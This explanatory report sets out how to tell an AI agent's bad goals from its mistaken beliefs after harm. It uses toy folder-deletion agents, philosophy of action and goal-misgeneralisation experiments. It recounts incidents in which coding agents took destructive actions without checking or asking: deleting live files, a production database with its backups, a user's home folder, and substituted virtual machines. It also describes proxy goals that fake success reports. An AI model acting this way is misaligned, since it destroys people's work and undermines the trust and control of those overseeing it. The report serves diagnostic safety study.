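# Telling bad goals from mistaken beliefs when a learned agent misbehaves

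## What the diagnosis separates, and why it matters

An AI system that does harm during a task may have a bad goal, or it may have an acceptable goal and a false belief about what its action will do. Either fault can produce the same act, but the two need different repairs and lead to different behaviour later, so anyone who investigates a harmful act has reason to ask which fault caused it.

Bad goals are hardest to tell from mistaken beliefs in a learned agent, a system whose way of choosing actions comes from training rather than rules written by a programmer. A programmer who wrote a rule for deleting files can explain its purpose. But training produces a very large set of numbers, none labelled as a goal or a belief, so investigators have to infer the agent's goals and beliefs from its actions, any reasoning it wrote down, and sometimes measurements of its internal states.

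### Two agents that delete the same folder

Suppose an agent must free disk space to finish a job. It can ask the owner of a large folder for permission to delete it, which gives a 0.6 chance of finishing, since the owner may refuse or not answer. Or it can delete the folder without asking, which gives a 0.9 chance. The folder may hold somebody's only copy of their work, and the agent believes with probability *p* that deletion will destroy that copy. The agent values finishing at 1 and gives the loss a weight *h* on the same scale.

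Asking is then worth 0.6, and deleting is worth 0.9 − *p* × *h*. The agent deletes when deleting is worth more, that is, when *p* × *h* < 0.3.

| Agent | *p* | *h* | *p* × *h* | Worth of deleting | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.805 | 0.60 |

Both agents delete the folder, which did hold the only copy, so someone who sees only the deletion cannot tell them apart. Agent A gives the loss twice as much weight as finishing the job, but it is mistaken about what the folder holds. Agent B knows what the folder holds and gives the loss only a tenth of the weight of finishing the job.

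If both agents learn for certain that no other copy exists, *p* becomes 1. A's product rises to 2, so A asks for permission, as it would for any *p* of at least 0.15. B's product rises only from 0.095 to 0.1, which is its maximum because a probability cannot exceed 1. No information about the folder's contents will therefore make B ask, and B would do so only if its *h* were above 0.3.

A and B also behave differently in new situations. Suppose the quickest way to finish a job would crash a server running a colleague's calculation, and both agents know this. With the same chances and weights as before, A asks first and B goes ahead. A's mistake was about one folder, but B's indifference affects every task in which someone else could lose something. A isn't always easier to work with, though. If it wrongly thinks a folder of junk has an even chance of being precious, it will stop and ask unnecessarily,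 while B will get on with the work.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from September 2026 that looks much like A's. A developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. According to TechRadar, the agent did not recognise the junctions as pointers. Its cleanup followed them and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

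Other cases are less clear. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, which Jacobs reprints in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a test area separate from the live system, and had not checked. Taken at face value, this explanation indicates a low *p* and therefore A's fault.

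The missing check fits A less well. Suppose the disk-space example had a third option, which is to look at the backup records and find out whether another copy exists. A expects to find a copy in 95 per cent of cases. It would delete in those cases and ask in the rest, averaging 0.885 instead of 0.80, so it should look unless doing so would lower its score by more than 0.085. B would delete whatever the records showed, so looking is worth nothing to it. An agent that skips an easy check before a destructive command therefore looks a little more like B, or like an agent that never thought of checking. The agent's own account doesn't settle much either, since the agent produced it afterwards and on request.

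The choice of repair depends on the diagnosis. Better documentation, clearer labels and a better grasp of the tools would all help A, and a more capable successor to A should make fewer such mistakes. A more capable B would finish more jobs in ways that harm other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, a definition that fits B but not A. It also warns that growing capabilities could let systems pursue such goals more effectively.

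Evaluators have begun to sort cases in roughly this way. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a work on agents that operate a computer for a user, separates "true unintended behaviors" from "general mistakes", in which an agent with a harmless aim does harm because its capabilities are limited. The stated purpose is to find the safety problems that better capabilities alone won't remove. The paper uses the agent's written reasoning to judge whether the harmful behaviour was an intended goal. B is hard to classify by that test because it planned the deletion knowing full well what would be lost, but the loss was a side effect it thought trivial and never its goal.

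Some protections work without any diagnosis. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because his cloud provider let a single call erase a volume with no confirmation and kept the backups on that same volume. A confirmation step that the agent could not complete alone, or a backup stored elsewhere, guards against A and B equally. We need the diagnosis to decide what to do with the agent and what to give it access to next.

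### Goals, beliefs and the step between them

An agent's policy gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. Under A's policy, it deletes the folder as A found it, but if a label marked the same folder as the only copy, A would ask instead. B would delete the folder in both cases. A single incident shows a policy's action in only one situation, and in this one both agents delete the folder.

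A reward function assigns a number to how good each state or transition is. A's gives 1 to finishing and −2 to the loss, while B's gives 1 and −0.1. Only the ratio between the numbers matters, since doubling both changes no choice. The same term also refers to the scores that developers give in training, which may not match the goal an agent ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an older experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. So penalising data loss throughout training does not show that *h* is large.

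The planner is the procedure that turns a goal and beliefs into a policy, and it may be imperfect. The term comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which models a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into a policy. Their planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias, including any false beliefs. Treating beliefs as a separate input makes the difference between A and B visible. Both use the same planner, which calculates the value of each option and picks the option with the higher value. An agent whose planner sometimes dropped the *p* × *h* term would delete the folder even with A's weight and B's knowledge.

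A final goal is what the agent pursues for its own sake, including how much weight it gives to avoiding each harm. A and B both want to finish the job, but their final goals differ because they give different weights, 2 and 0.1, to avoiding harm.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it believes doing so serves a final goal. Freeing disk space is instrumental for both agents, and neither would do it if the disk were larger. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a simple instrumental goal in a language model agent that moves through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The model may have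 kept some belief that keys help, or it may have come to favour keys slightly for their own sake. As in the disk-space example, the behaviour alone fits both explanations.

It helps to distinguish two kinds of belief. A means-end belief is about what an action will bring about, and *p* measures one such belief, that deleting this folder will destroy the only copy. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give a formal version. They represent the agent as if it ran on an internal model of causes and effects, and they define a belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from that model, such as 80 per cent confidence that a certain decision will lead to a certain event. They call an agent grounded when its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the actual effects. By this definition, A is not grounded with respect to this folder.

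A mistaken means-end belief is also the most likely explanation for a fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux described the fault in July 2026 in a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted. In a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to create a temporary directory, and then deleted $HOME itself. By calling this "an honest mistake", Sottiaux diagnosed an acceptable aim and an error about what the command would remove.

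A situational belief concerns the agent's circumstances, such as whether a target is real or whether an action is permitted. It often leads to a means-end belief. For example, an agent that believes the machine it is working on is a disposable test copy will conclude that deletion destroys nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) raises the possibility that careless behaviour comes from a model's mistaken belief that it is only in a toy environment.

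The same document shows how easily one explanation can mix goals and beliefs. A user authorised OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The model could not find them, so it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work to both overeagerness to complete the task and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Overeagerness is part of the goal, since it means putting a heavy weight on finishing relative to the harm done along the way. The assumption seems like a belief about the situation, although a model that gave little weight to permission would act in much the same way. OpenAI does not say how much each contributed to the loss of the machines.

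### Two senses of "instrumentally bad"

Here, "instrumentally bad" behaviour means harmful behaviour that the agent adopts as a means to something else. In philosophy, the phrase more naturally suggests behaviour that serves the agent's own ends poorly. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* describes people as instrumentally irrational when they fail to take necessary and effective means to their ends, like someone who decides to give up smoking but does nothing about it.

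B's deletion is harmful, but it is a very effective means, with a 0.9 chance of finishing against 0.6. An agent that kept writing to an owner who never answers would harm nobody but make no progress. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) notes that instrumental goals can be harmful even when the terminal, or final, goal is not. Its main example is the pursuit of money, which helps with nearly any aim.

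The outcome was bad by A's own weights, since even a finished job leaves it at 1 − 2 = −1, but deletion was the better option given what A believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates the question of what an agent ought to intend, or has reason to intend, from the question of whether its attitudes fit together. Both agents' attitudes fit together, so looking for an inconsistency inside either one would find nothing. A's fault is that its belief doesn't match the world, while B's is in what it values.

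### Goals and beliefs as a predictive description

This report describes what agents want and believe without assuming that they have minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this predicts what it will do, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the strategy carries no commitment about the system's real nature. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, a description that helps an observer guess what bears will do as the climate warms. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that even a thermostat plausibly represents one temperature and aims at another, and that "model" and "goal" are less controversial words than "belief" and "desire".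 In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the standard theory of desire, on which a desire depends on what moves a system to act and need not be conscious. Philosophers also dispute whether there is always a fact about which goals an agent has, but we can use the words to make predictions without settling that dispute. The strategy is harder to apply to language models than to bears because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes, one can safely assume that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, whereas researchers still disagree about what drives a language model has, if any.

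## Stating the explanation as an end and a belief about means

We can explain why an agent deleted a folder by naming an end it had, a belief that deleting the folder would serve that end, and the step that led from these two to the deletion. Philosophers have long explained human action this way. They argue largely about what has gone wrong when these parts don't fit together, which an investigator also wants to know.

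### Kant on ends and means

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else that the agent wills or might will, as when someone must take a drug to get well. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, whatever other ends the agent has.

Kant bases hypothetical imperatives on the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are indispensable to it and in his control, insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions. The last condition allows for someone who wills an end but neglects the means. If that were impossible, there would be no point in telling anyone to take the means.

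Kant calls this principle analytic because it follows from the concept of willing an end. To will a result is to think of oneself as causing it, and therefore as using some means. Finding out which means will work takes synthetic propositions, which add something the concepts alone do not contain. His example is dividing a line into two equal parts. We have to learn from geometry that a reliable method requires drawing two arcs from the endpoints. But if someone knows there is no other way and fully wills the result, it follows analytically that he wills drawing the arcs.

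Agent A in the disk-space example goes wrong in the synthetic part, so it can reason correctly from its end to its means and still do harm.

Skilful action does not show that the end is good either. Kant compares the physician's rules for curing a patient with the poisoner's rules for killing one, and judges them equally good as rules because each serves its purpose perfectly. The physician and the poisoner may agree about every drug and dose. Agent A is like a physician who picks up a mislabelled bottle and may kill as surely as the poisoner. Agent B is closer to the poisoner, although B does not want the loss.

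Some ends are too vague to determine which means would achieve them. Kant observes that everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say exactly what that involves. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be a long misery, so guidance on how to be happy can only be advice. An instruction such as "tidy up this disk" is vague in the same way, because it doesn't specify which folders to delete. An agent that deletes the wrong one may have known exactly what its command would do and meant no harm, but understood the end differently from the user. An investigator therefore has to find out what end the agent took from its instructions before looking for a bad goal or a false belief.

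Kant also saw that good conduct can hide the end it serves. A person who never makes a lying promise may be acting on principle or afraid of losing people's trust if the lie comes out. Kant argues that no example can settle which, because our not perceiving a further cause doesn't prove there is none. Likewise, an agent that always asks before deleting may give weight to the owner's loss, or may ask only because it expects its operators to shut it down if it doesn't.

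### Desires, beliefs and acting on them

Kant's principle concerns what a rational agent wills. The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a psychological counterpart in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He argued that the primary reason for an action consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A pro-attitude may be a want, an urge or a sense of duty. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He flipped the switch because he wanted light and believed that flipping it would light the room, but he did not intentionally alert the prowler. Similarly, A intentionally frees disk space and unintentionally destroys somebody's work.

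Davidson also held that the pair must cause the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he held this because we often have many reasons for an action, but only one of them is the reason we did it. Suppose an agent needs disk space and also has an old instruction to remove outdated files. Deleting the folder would serve both ends, but only the end that caused the deletion explains it.

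Even when a desire and a belief cause a movement, they may cause it in the wrong way. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) has a heading for these "deviant causal chains". In Davidson's later example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Something similar could happen with a coding agent if it wrote down a deletion command while weighing its options and a faulty tool ran the command at once.

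Michael Smith, who defends a view like Davidson's, distinguishes the cause of a belief from the reason for acting. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Smith illustrate this with a drunk man standing on somebody's foot. His motivating reason is his desire to hurt the person and his belief that standing on the foot hurts them. His drunkenness explains why he thinks this is the best way to hurt them, but it is not part of his reason. He also has a normative reason to get off the foot, meaning a consideration that really counts in favour of doing so. Like the drunkenness, a misleading label on a folder explains how A came to have its belief but is not part of A's reason for acting.

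Smith distinguishes desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit". A belief that something is so tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is not so, while a desire for the same thing tends to persist and disposes its holder to bring it about. Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar contrast using a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If either list does not match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should correct his list. So if an agent sees that its job has not finished, a belief that it has finished should disappear, while a desire to finish it should lead to more work. Smith's test is rough, since a badly trained agent might keep a belief against all evidence.

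Humeans about motivation, named after David Hume, think that action requires only a desire and a belief. *A treatise of humean nature* defends a strong version of this view, on which no mental state is necessary for action except a desire and a suitable means-end belief. That may be right about which states an action requires, but an agent may have both states and still not act on them.

Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise shows why adding another state would not close the gap. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses its conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if the first ones are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too and still refuses the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives a practical version. Someone has an end and believes a certain means is necessary for it, but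 does not intend the means. Giving him the further end of being rational is futile, because he will fail to apply that end as well. Similarly, an instruction to take foreseen harm seriously may do nothing for an agent whose planner ignores foreseen harm, because the instruction adds a goal when the fault is in how the agent uses the goals it has.

### What an incoherent agent has to change

An agent is means-end coherent if it takes, or at least intends, the means it believes necessary to an end it still holds. According to the encyclopedia's narrow definition, an agent is incoherent when it intends an end, believes it will achieve that end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

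Each clause excludes a case in which nothing is wrong. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and believes this must cause pain, need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz noted that incoherence may be very rare once these cases are set aside.

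Neither A nor B is incoherent in this sense, because asking the owner is another way to finish the job, so deletion isn't necessary. Brunero points out that the standard requirement covers only means that the agent believes necessary, whereas Sergio Tenenbaum's rival theory covers sufficient means too. To make the standard requirement apply, suppose nobody can reach the owner and nothing else on the disk can be deleted. An agent intends to finish, believes it will do so only if it decides now to delete the folder, and does not decide to delete it. It also doesn't abandon the job, but keeps restarting it on a full disk.

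Philosophers disagree about what such an agent ought to do, and the dispute turns on how much of the sentence the word "ought" governs:

- **Wide scope:** the agent ought to see to it that, if it intends the end and believes the means necessary, it intends the means.
- **Narrow scope:** if the agent intends the end and believes the means necessary, it ought to intend the means.

On the wide-scope reading, the agent can comply by deleting the folder, giving up the job, or ceasing to believe that deletion is necessary. Thomas Hill proposed this reading in 1973, and John Broome later defended a version that mentions the belief. On the narrow-scope reading, an agent that has the end and the belief ought to delete the folder.

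Schroeder (2005) argues in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that Kant held the narrow-scope view. A wide-scope requirement applies to everybody, whatever their ends, so it would be a categorical imperative. But Kant says that only the moral imperative raises the difficult question of how an imperative without a presupposition is possible. Schroeder adds that Kant derives the requirement from the concept of willing an end, whereas a wide-scope requirement would have to come from the concept of an agent. Kant scholars still dispute this reading.

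The main objection to the narrow reading is that it lets an agent "bootstrap" a reason into existence by adopting an end. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only by intending to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, he ought to intend the murder simply because he has that end and that belief. The wide reading avoids this because he can satisfy it by giving up the end. Schroeder answers the objection on Kant's behalf by limiting the imperative to ends that reason sets, which would exclude the ruler's. But Rippon points out, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, that restrictions of this kind leave no room to explain what is rational about good reasoning towards a bad end, such as that of Kant's poisoner.

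The wide reading has trouble with ends that the agent cannot change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* imagines a ruler who can revise neither his ambition nor his belief, so he can comply only by intending the murder. If he ought to comply, and ought to take whatever means compliance needs, he ought to intend the murder. The same problem would arise for an agent whose training had made it unable to abandon a job. One reply is that someone who ought to achieve an end does not always have an obligation to take the means it needs. A professor ought to review a book and can do so only by accepting the commission, but if he will never write the review, he arguably ought to decline. Michael Bratman replies that coherence matters because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that this reason no longer applies when we cannot revise our ends. John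 Brunero objects that someone who doesn't know his end is fixed can still deliberate and govern himself.

Giving up a belief merely to restore coherence also seems less rational than the other two ways out, taking the means or dropping the end, because beliefs should be based on evidence. This matters for diagnosis because an agent could escape a conflict by changing its beliefs. For example, an agent that wants to finish and also wants to spare the folder might persuade itself, with no new evidence, that a backup must exist. It would then have the same false belief as A, but the belief would come from the weight it puts on finishing. Correcting the belief would fix this case, but the agent would still put the same weight on finishing, which could lead it to form another false belief.

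Christine Korsgaard argued in 1997 that the instrumental requirement to take the means to one's ends cannot be the only norm. Agents must be able to violate a norm for it to be a requirement. But if an agent's end is simply whatever it is moved to pursue, an agent that neglects the means was not pursuing that end, so it cannot violate the requirement. Korsgaard concludes that willing an end involves regarding it as worth pursuing, and that we therefore need a further norm for ends.

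One can accept her premise without accepting the conclusion, because an agent's other behaviour can show that it has an end. Jonathan Way observes that someone who intends an end spends effort monitoring progress towards it and stays ready to take means to it. The agent that keeps restarting its job plainly has the end of finishing, whether or not any norm recommends that end. Her premise is still a useful warning to investigators. Anyone who infers an agent's goal by assuming that it always acts well on its goals, as charitable interpreters tend to, has ruled out a faulty step before looking for one.

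Raz doubts that we always have a reason to be coherent. He thinks incoherence shows that an agent's rational capacities are working badly, but there may be nothing good about their working well in someone with a fixed intention to kill his boss. The usual reply is that incoherence seems to call for a response, because when we point it out, we are advising the person to change something. Niko Kolodny thinks it only seems that way because we are reminding the person of what he already believes he has reason to do. The encyclopedia answers with a case in which the person believes the opposite. A woman knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, but she comes to intend to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary to carry out the plan. She goes against her own judgement about her reasons, yet she does seem to satisfy some requirement.

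An investigator can leave that dispute open. If an agent believes it will achieve its end only by intending the means, and it does not intend them, then either the belief is false or the agent will fail to achieve the end. Raz and Kolodny can both accept this.

### Locating the fault

Incoherence does not show which part to revise. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. She could resolve the conflict by giving up any one of these beliefs. Similarly, the agent that keeps restarting its job could restore coherence by deleting the folder, abandoning the job or discovering a cache it could clear instead, and the choice would matter a great deal to the folder's owner.

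A harmful agent can be coherent, and then the investigator has only the three parts to examine. A very short explanation of the disk-space case is that the agent wanted to finish, believed that deleting the folder would let it finish, and so deleted it. This explanation is true of both A and B. They differ over a side effect that, like the pain in the dentist example, neither agent needed to intend. A useful explanation therefore has to include, as part of the end, how much weight the agent gives to harm and, as part of its beliefs, what it thinks the action will do besides serving its purpose.

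With those additions, we can describe a third agent, C, which has A's weight and B's knowledge but a planner that leaves out the loss. By C's own weights, deleting is worth 0.9 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.0 and asking is worth 0.6, but C deletes because its planner compares 0.9 with 0.6.

| Agent | Weight on the loss | Believed chance of the loss | Step from goal and belief to action | What would make it ask |
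|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.05 | Counts the loss | Learning what the folder holds |
| B | 0.1 | 0.95 | Counts the loss | A greater weight on the loss |
| C | 2 | 0.95 | Leaves the loss out | A planner that counts the loss |

Telling C that no other copy exists does not change its choice, so on that evidence C looks like B. But raising the weight from 2 to 10 would not change C's choice either, whereas a large enough weight would make B ask.

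Leaving the weights out can also make a sound agent look faulty. In the case where nobody can reach the owner, if abandoning the job is worth 0, A deletes while it holds its false belief because deleting is worth 0.80 to it. Once A learns that no other copy exists, deleting is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and A abandons the job. An observer who thought finishing was A's only end would see A refuse the only means to it. In fact, A abandons the job because the loss from deleting outweighs the value of finishing. B, with the same information, values deletion at 0.8 and deletes.

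Some means are also weaker evidence about an agent than others. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to AI systems. Once designers, training or users have imposed an end on a system, it needs certain enabling conditions to achieve that end in its environment. Free disk space is such a condition here, and an agent with almost any values would seek it if it had this job. Deleting the folder is not necessary as long as the agent can ask. Its choice between asking and deleting is therefore better evidence about its weights and beliefs than its wanting space.

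### Whether goals and beliefs are really separate

All of this assumes that an agent's weights and its probabilities are different things. Some philosophers have suggested that a single state can be both a belief and a desire, which Williams calls a "besire" in *Towards a Procedural Deontology*, an undergraduate prize essay. The judgement that it is wrong to destroy other people's work might be one, if it both describes the act and restrains the agent from doing it. Smith replies that one element can be present without the other. A depressed person may still believe that it would be good to help a friend but lose all inclination to do it. Similarly, an agent might correctly answer that a deletion is wrong and then carry it out. Where this can happen, an investigator has to check both the judgement and the restraint. If the two were inseparable in some agent, changing one would change the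 other, and asking which was at fault would be pointless.

In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis used decision theory to try to refute a related view, that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as it believes the thing to be good. He was defending the Humean position that desire is what moves us, and that we are disposed to do what our beliefs indicate will serve our desires. The view he opposed can be written *V*(*X*) = *P*(*G*), where *X* is a proposition, such as that the folder is gone; *G* is the proposition that *X* is good; *V* is the strength of the agent's desire, on a scale from 0 to 1; and *P* is its degree of belief.

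*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out a simple version of Lewis's argument. The argument assumes Invariance, the principle that learning that *X* is true does not change how desirable *X* is. Since the thesis should hold both before and after the agent learns *X*, *P*(*G*) must equal *P*(*G* given *X*), which means that *G* must be independent of *X*.

Ordinary learning breaks that independence. Suppose *X* and *G* are independent and each has probability 1/2, so the four combinations of true and false have probability 1/4 each. The agent then learns that at least one of the two is true. This eliminates the combination in which both are false and raises the other three to 1/3 each. *G* is true in two of those three, so *P*(*G*) is now 2/3. *X* is also true in two of them, but *G* is true in only one of those two, so *P*(*G* given *X*) is still 1/2. An agent that updates its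 beliefs in the standard Bayesian way therefore cannot continue to satisfy both the thesis and Invariance.

The 2015 paper rejects Invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desirability is roughly how welcome a piece of news would be. Something certain to be true, such as "*X* or not-*X*", has a constant desirability. That constant is the average of the desirabilities of *X* and not-*X*, weighted by their probabilities. As *X* approaches certainty, not-*X* counts for less and less in the average, so the desirability of *X* must approach the constant. Intuitively, *X* is no longer news once one knows it, however welcome it would have been before. Desirability thus depends on probability, which Invariance denies. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also calls the argument unsound, and claims that principles Lewis accepted show an essential assumption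 to be false.

*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proves a stronger version of Lewis's result, but suggests that his opponents can avoid it by adopting a form of causal decision theory, by confining the result to impossibly idealised agents, or by denying that decision theory can express their view. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that opponents can also avoid it if the goodness of a proposition depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. So Lewis's argument does not securely prove that goals and beliefs are separate. Even if it were sound, we would learn little from it about a trained model, because it concerns what rationality permits, and a model may be irrational.

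The simple thesis fails even if we reject Invariance, because the 2015 paper refutes every version of it that allows only two levels of goodness. The view that Broome (1991) recommends to both Humeans and their opponents in *Desire, belief and expectation* survives. On this view, a rational agent desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which is an average over how good the thing might be. The disk-space agents fit this pattern. A's desire to delete the folder has a strength of 0.80, which depends partly on a belief. We therefore can't separate goal from belief by looking at how much an agent wants to delete something. We have to look at the values it puts on final outcomes, and even those may depend on what it believes.

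Another agent, D, gives the loss a weight of 2 if the owner treasures the work and 0 if the owner thinks it junk, and it puts the chance that the owner treasures it at 5 per cent. Its expected weight is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, the same as B's. D therefore deletes whenever B does, and learning that no other copy exists affects D no more than it affects B. But if D learns that the owner treasures the work, its weight rises to 2 and it asks first, while B still deletes. Someone who corrected only D's beliefs about backups would conclude that D has a bad goal, when its mistake is about how much the owner values the work.

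A goal is hardest to separate from a belief about means when the means is part of the end. In the encyclopedia's examples, flicking a switch causes a room to be lit, but playing a particular measure is part of playing a sonata. Suppose a company tells an agent to remove all of a former client's data. Deleting one of the client's folders is part of that end, so the agent cannot be mistaken about whether the deletion contributes to it. It can still be mistaken about whose folder it is, and if it destroys another client's work because of that mistake, it has A's kind of fault. If an agent's end were instead to make a rival's project no longer exist, deleting the project would also be part of the end. Correcting the agent about whose project it was might stop it from deleting someone else's by mistake, but correcting it about what deletion leads to would not stop it from deleting the rival's.

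## Listing the rival explanations of one bad action

An investigator who tests only one explanation of a harmful act will often find support for it, because several explanations fit the same act. It is safer to list every explanation and what it predicts before running any test. The table does this for an agent that deleted somebody's folder to make room for a job.

| Explanation | In the folder case | What it predicts when circumstances change | What would repair it |
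|---|---|---|---|
| Bad final goal | The agent gives little weight to the owner's loss | It still deletes after learning that no other copy exists, and does similar harm in other jobs | Training that changes the weight, and less access until then |
| Proxy goal | The agent wants the job to report success, which in training always meant that the user was satisfied | It behaves well while the two go together, but fakes a success report where it can | Training on cases in which the two come apart |
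| Former means pursued for its own sake | The agent wants free disk space, which used to help it finish jobs | It clears space on a disk with plenty of room, and looks for another way if it cannot delete | Rewarding results instead of steps, and training on cases in which the step is useless |
| False means-end belief | The agent believes that another copy exists | It asks first once it learns what deletion would destroy | Accurate information, and a check before deleting |
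| False situational belief | The agent believes that it is in a test area, or that the owner has approved the deletion | It asks first once it learns where it is or what the owner wants | Clear labels, explicit permissions and clearer instructions |
| Failure of planning or coherence | The agent knows about the loss and gives it weight, but leaves it out when choosing | Facts about the folder change nothing, but making the agent compare outcomes step by step may | A planner that counts every known effect |
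| Habit | The agent runs a cleanup command whenever a disk-full warning appears | It runs the command on that cue even when deleting no longer helps, and does not run it without the cue | Retraining the response to the cue, or blocking the command |

A proxy goal is a kind of bad final goal, and a former means is usually a kind of proxy goal. They have separate rows because they arise differently and take different training to remove.

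Some rows are easy to confuse. An agent that misread "tidy up this disk" would look like B until someone told it what the user meant. A habit can look like a former means, since both lead to pointless deletions. Blocking the delete command helps distinguish them, because an agent that wants free space will try compressing or moving files, while an agent acting from habit has no aim that would lead it to try an alternative. Psychologists detect habits in a related way, by making an outcome worthless and watching whether the behaviour continues.

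More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that an agent's choice of goal was often inexplicable. An agent could also have both A's false belief about backups and B's low weight on the loss. It would keep deleting after we corrected the belief, and we might wrongly conclude that the belief was never false.

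A bad goal can also arise in more than one way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which developers train on an objective that does not capture what they want, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a goal that seems right in training but turns out wrong later. Both can happen to the same agent, according to the paper. To tell them apart, an investigator can score the harmful act with the reward function used in training. A high score means the developers rewarded the wrong thing, and a low score means the agent learned something other than what they rewarded.

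### Agents that stay capable but pursue the wrong goal

Early demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation came from games and simulated worlds. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it for an agent trained to maximise a reward *R* and then placed in an environment unlike the training one. The agent misgeneralises its goal if it now earns little reward under *R* because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, *R*′. If the agent instead does nothing sensible, that is a failure of capability.

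Their best-known experiment uses the game CoinRun. In training, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the right end. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies on its way to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it.

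Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed it slightly less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have. This might suggest a weak interest in coins, or it might come only from skill at avoiding hazards. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports retraining the standard agent and calls the second explanation plausible for a small advantage of this kind.

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent moves through a maze and earns reward only for opening chests. Each key opens one chest and is then used up. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key it could find did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered the value of its reward. It seemed to pursue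 keys for their own sake rather than as a means to opening chests, perhaps because keys gave more frequent signs of progress. The language model that picked up useless keys in a 2026 grid world may also have been pursuing them for their own sake.

Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. Explaining this seems to require two rows of the table: a desire for keys and a false belief that the pictures were keys it could collect.

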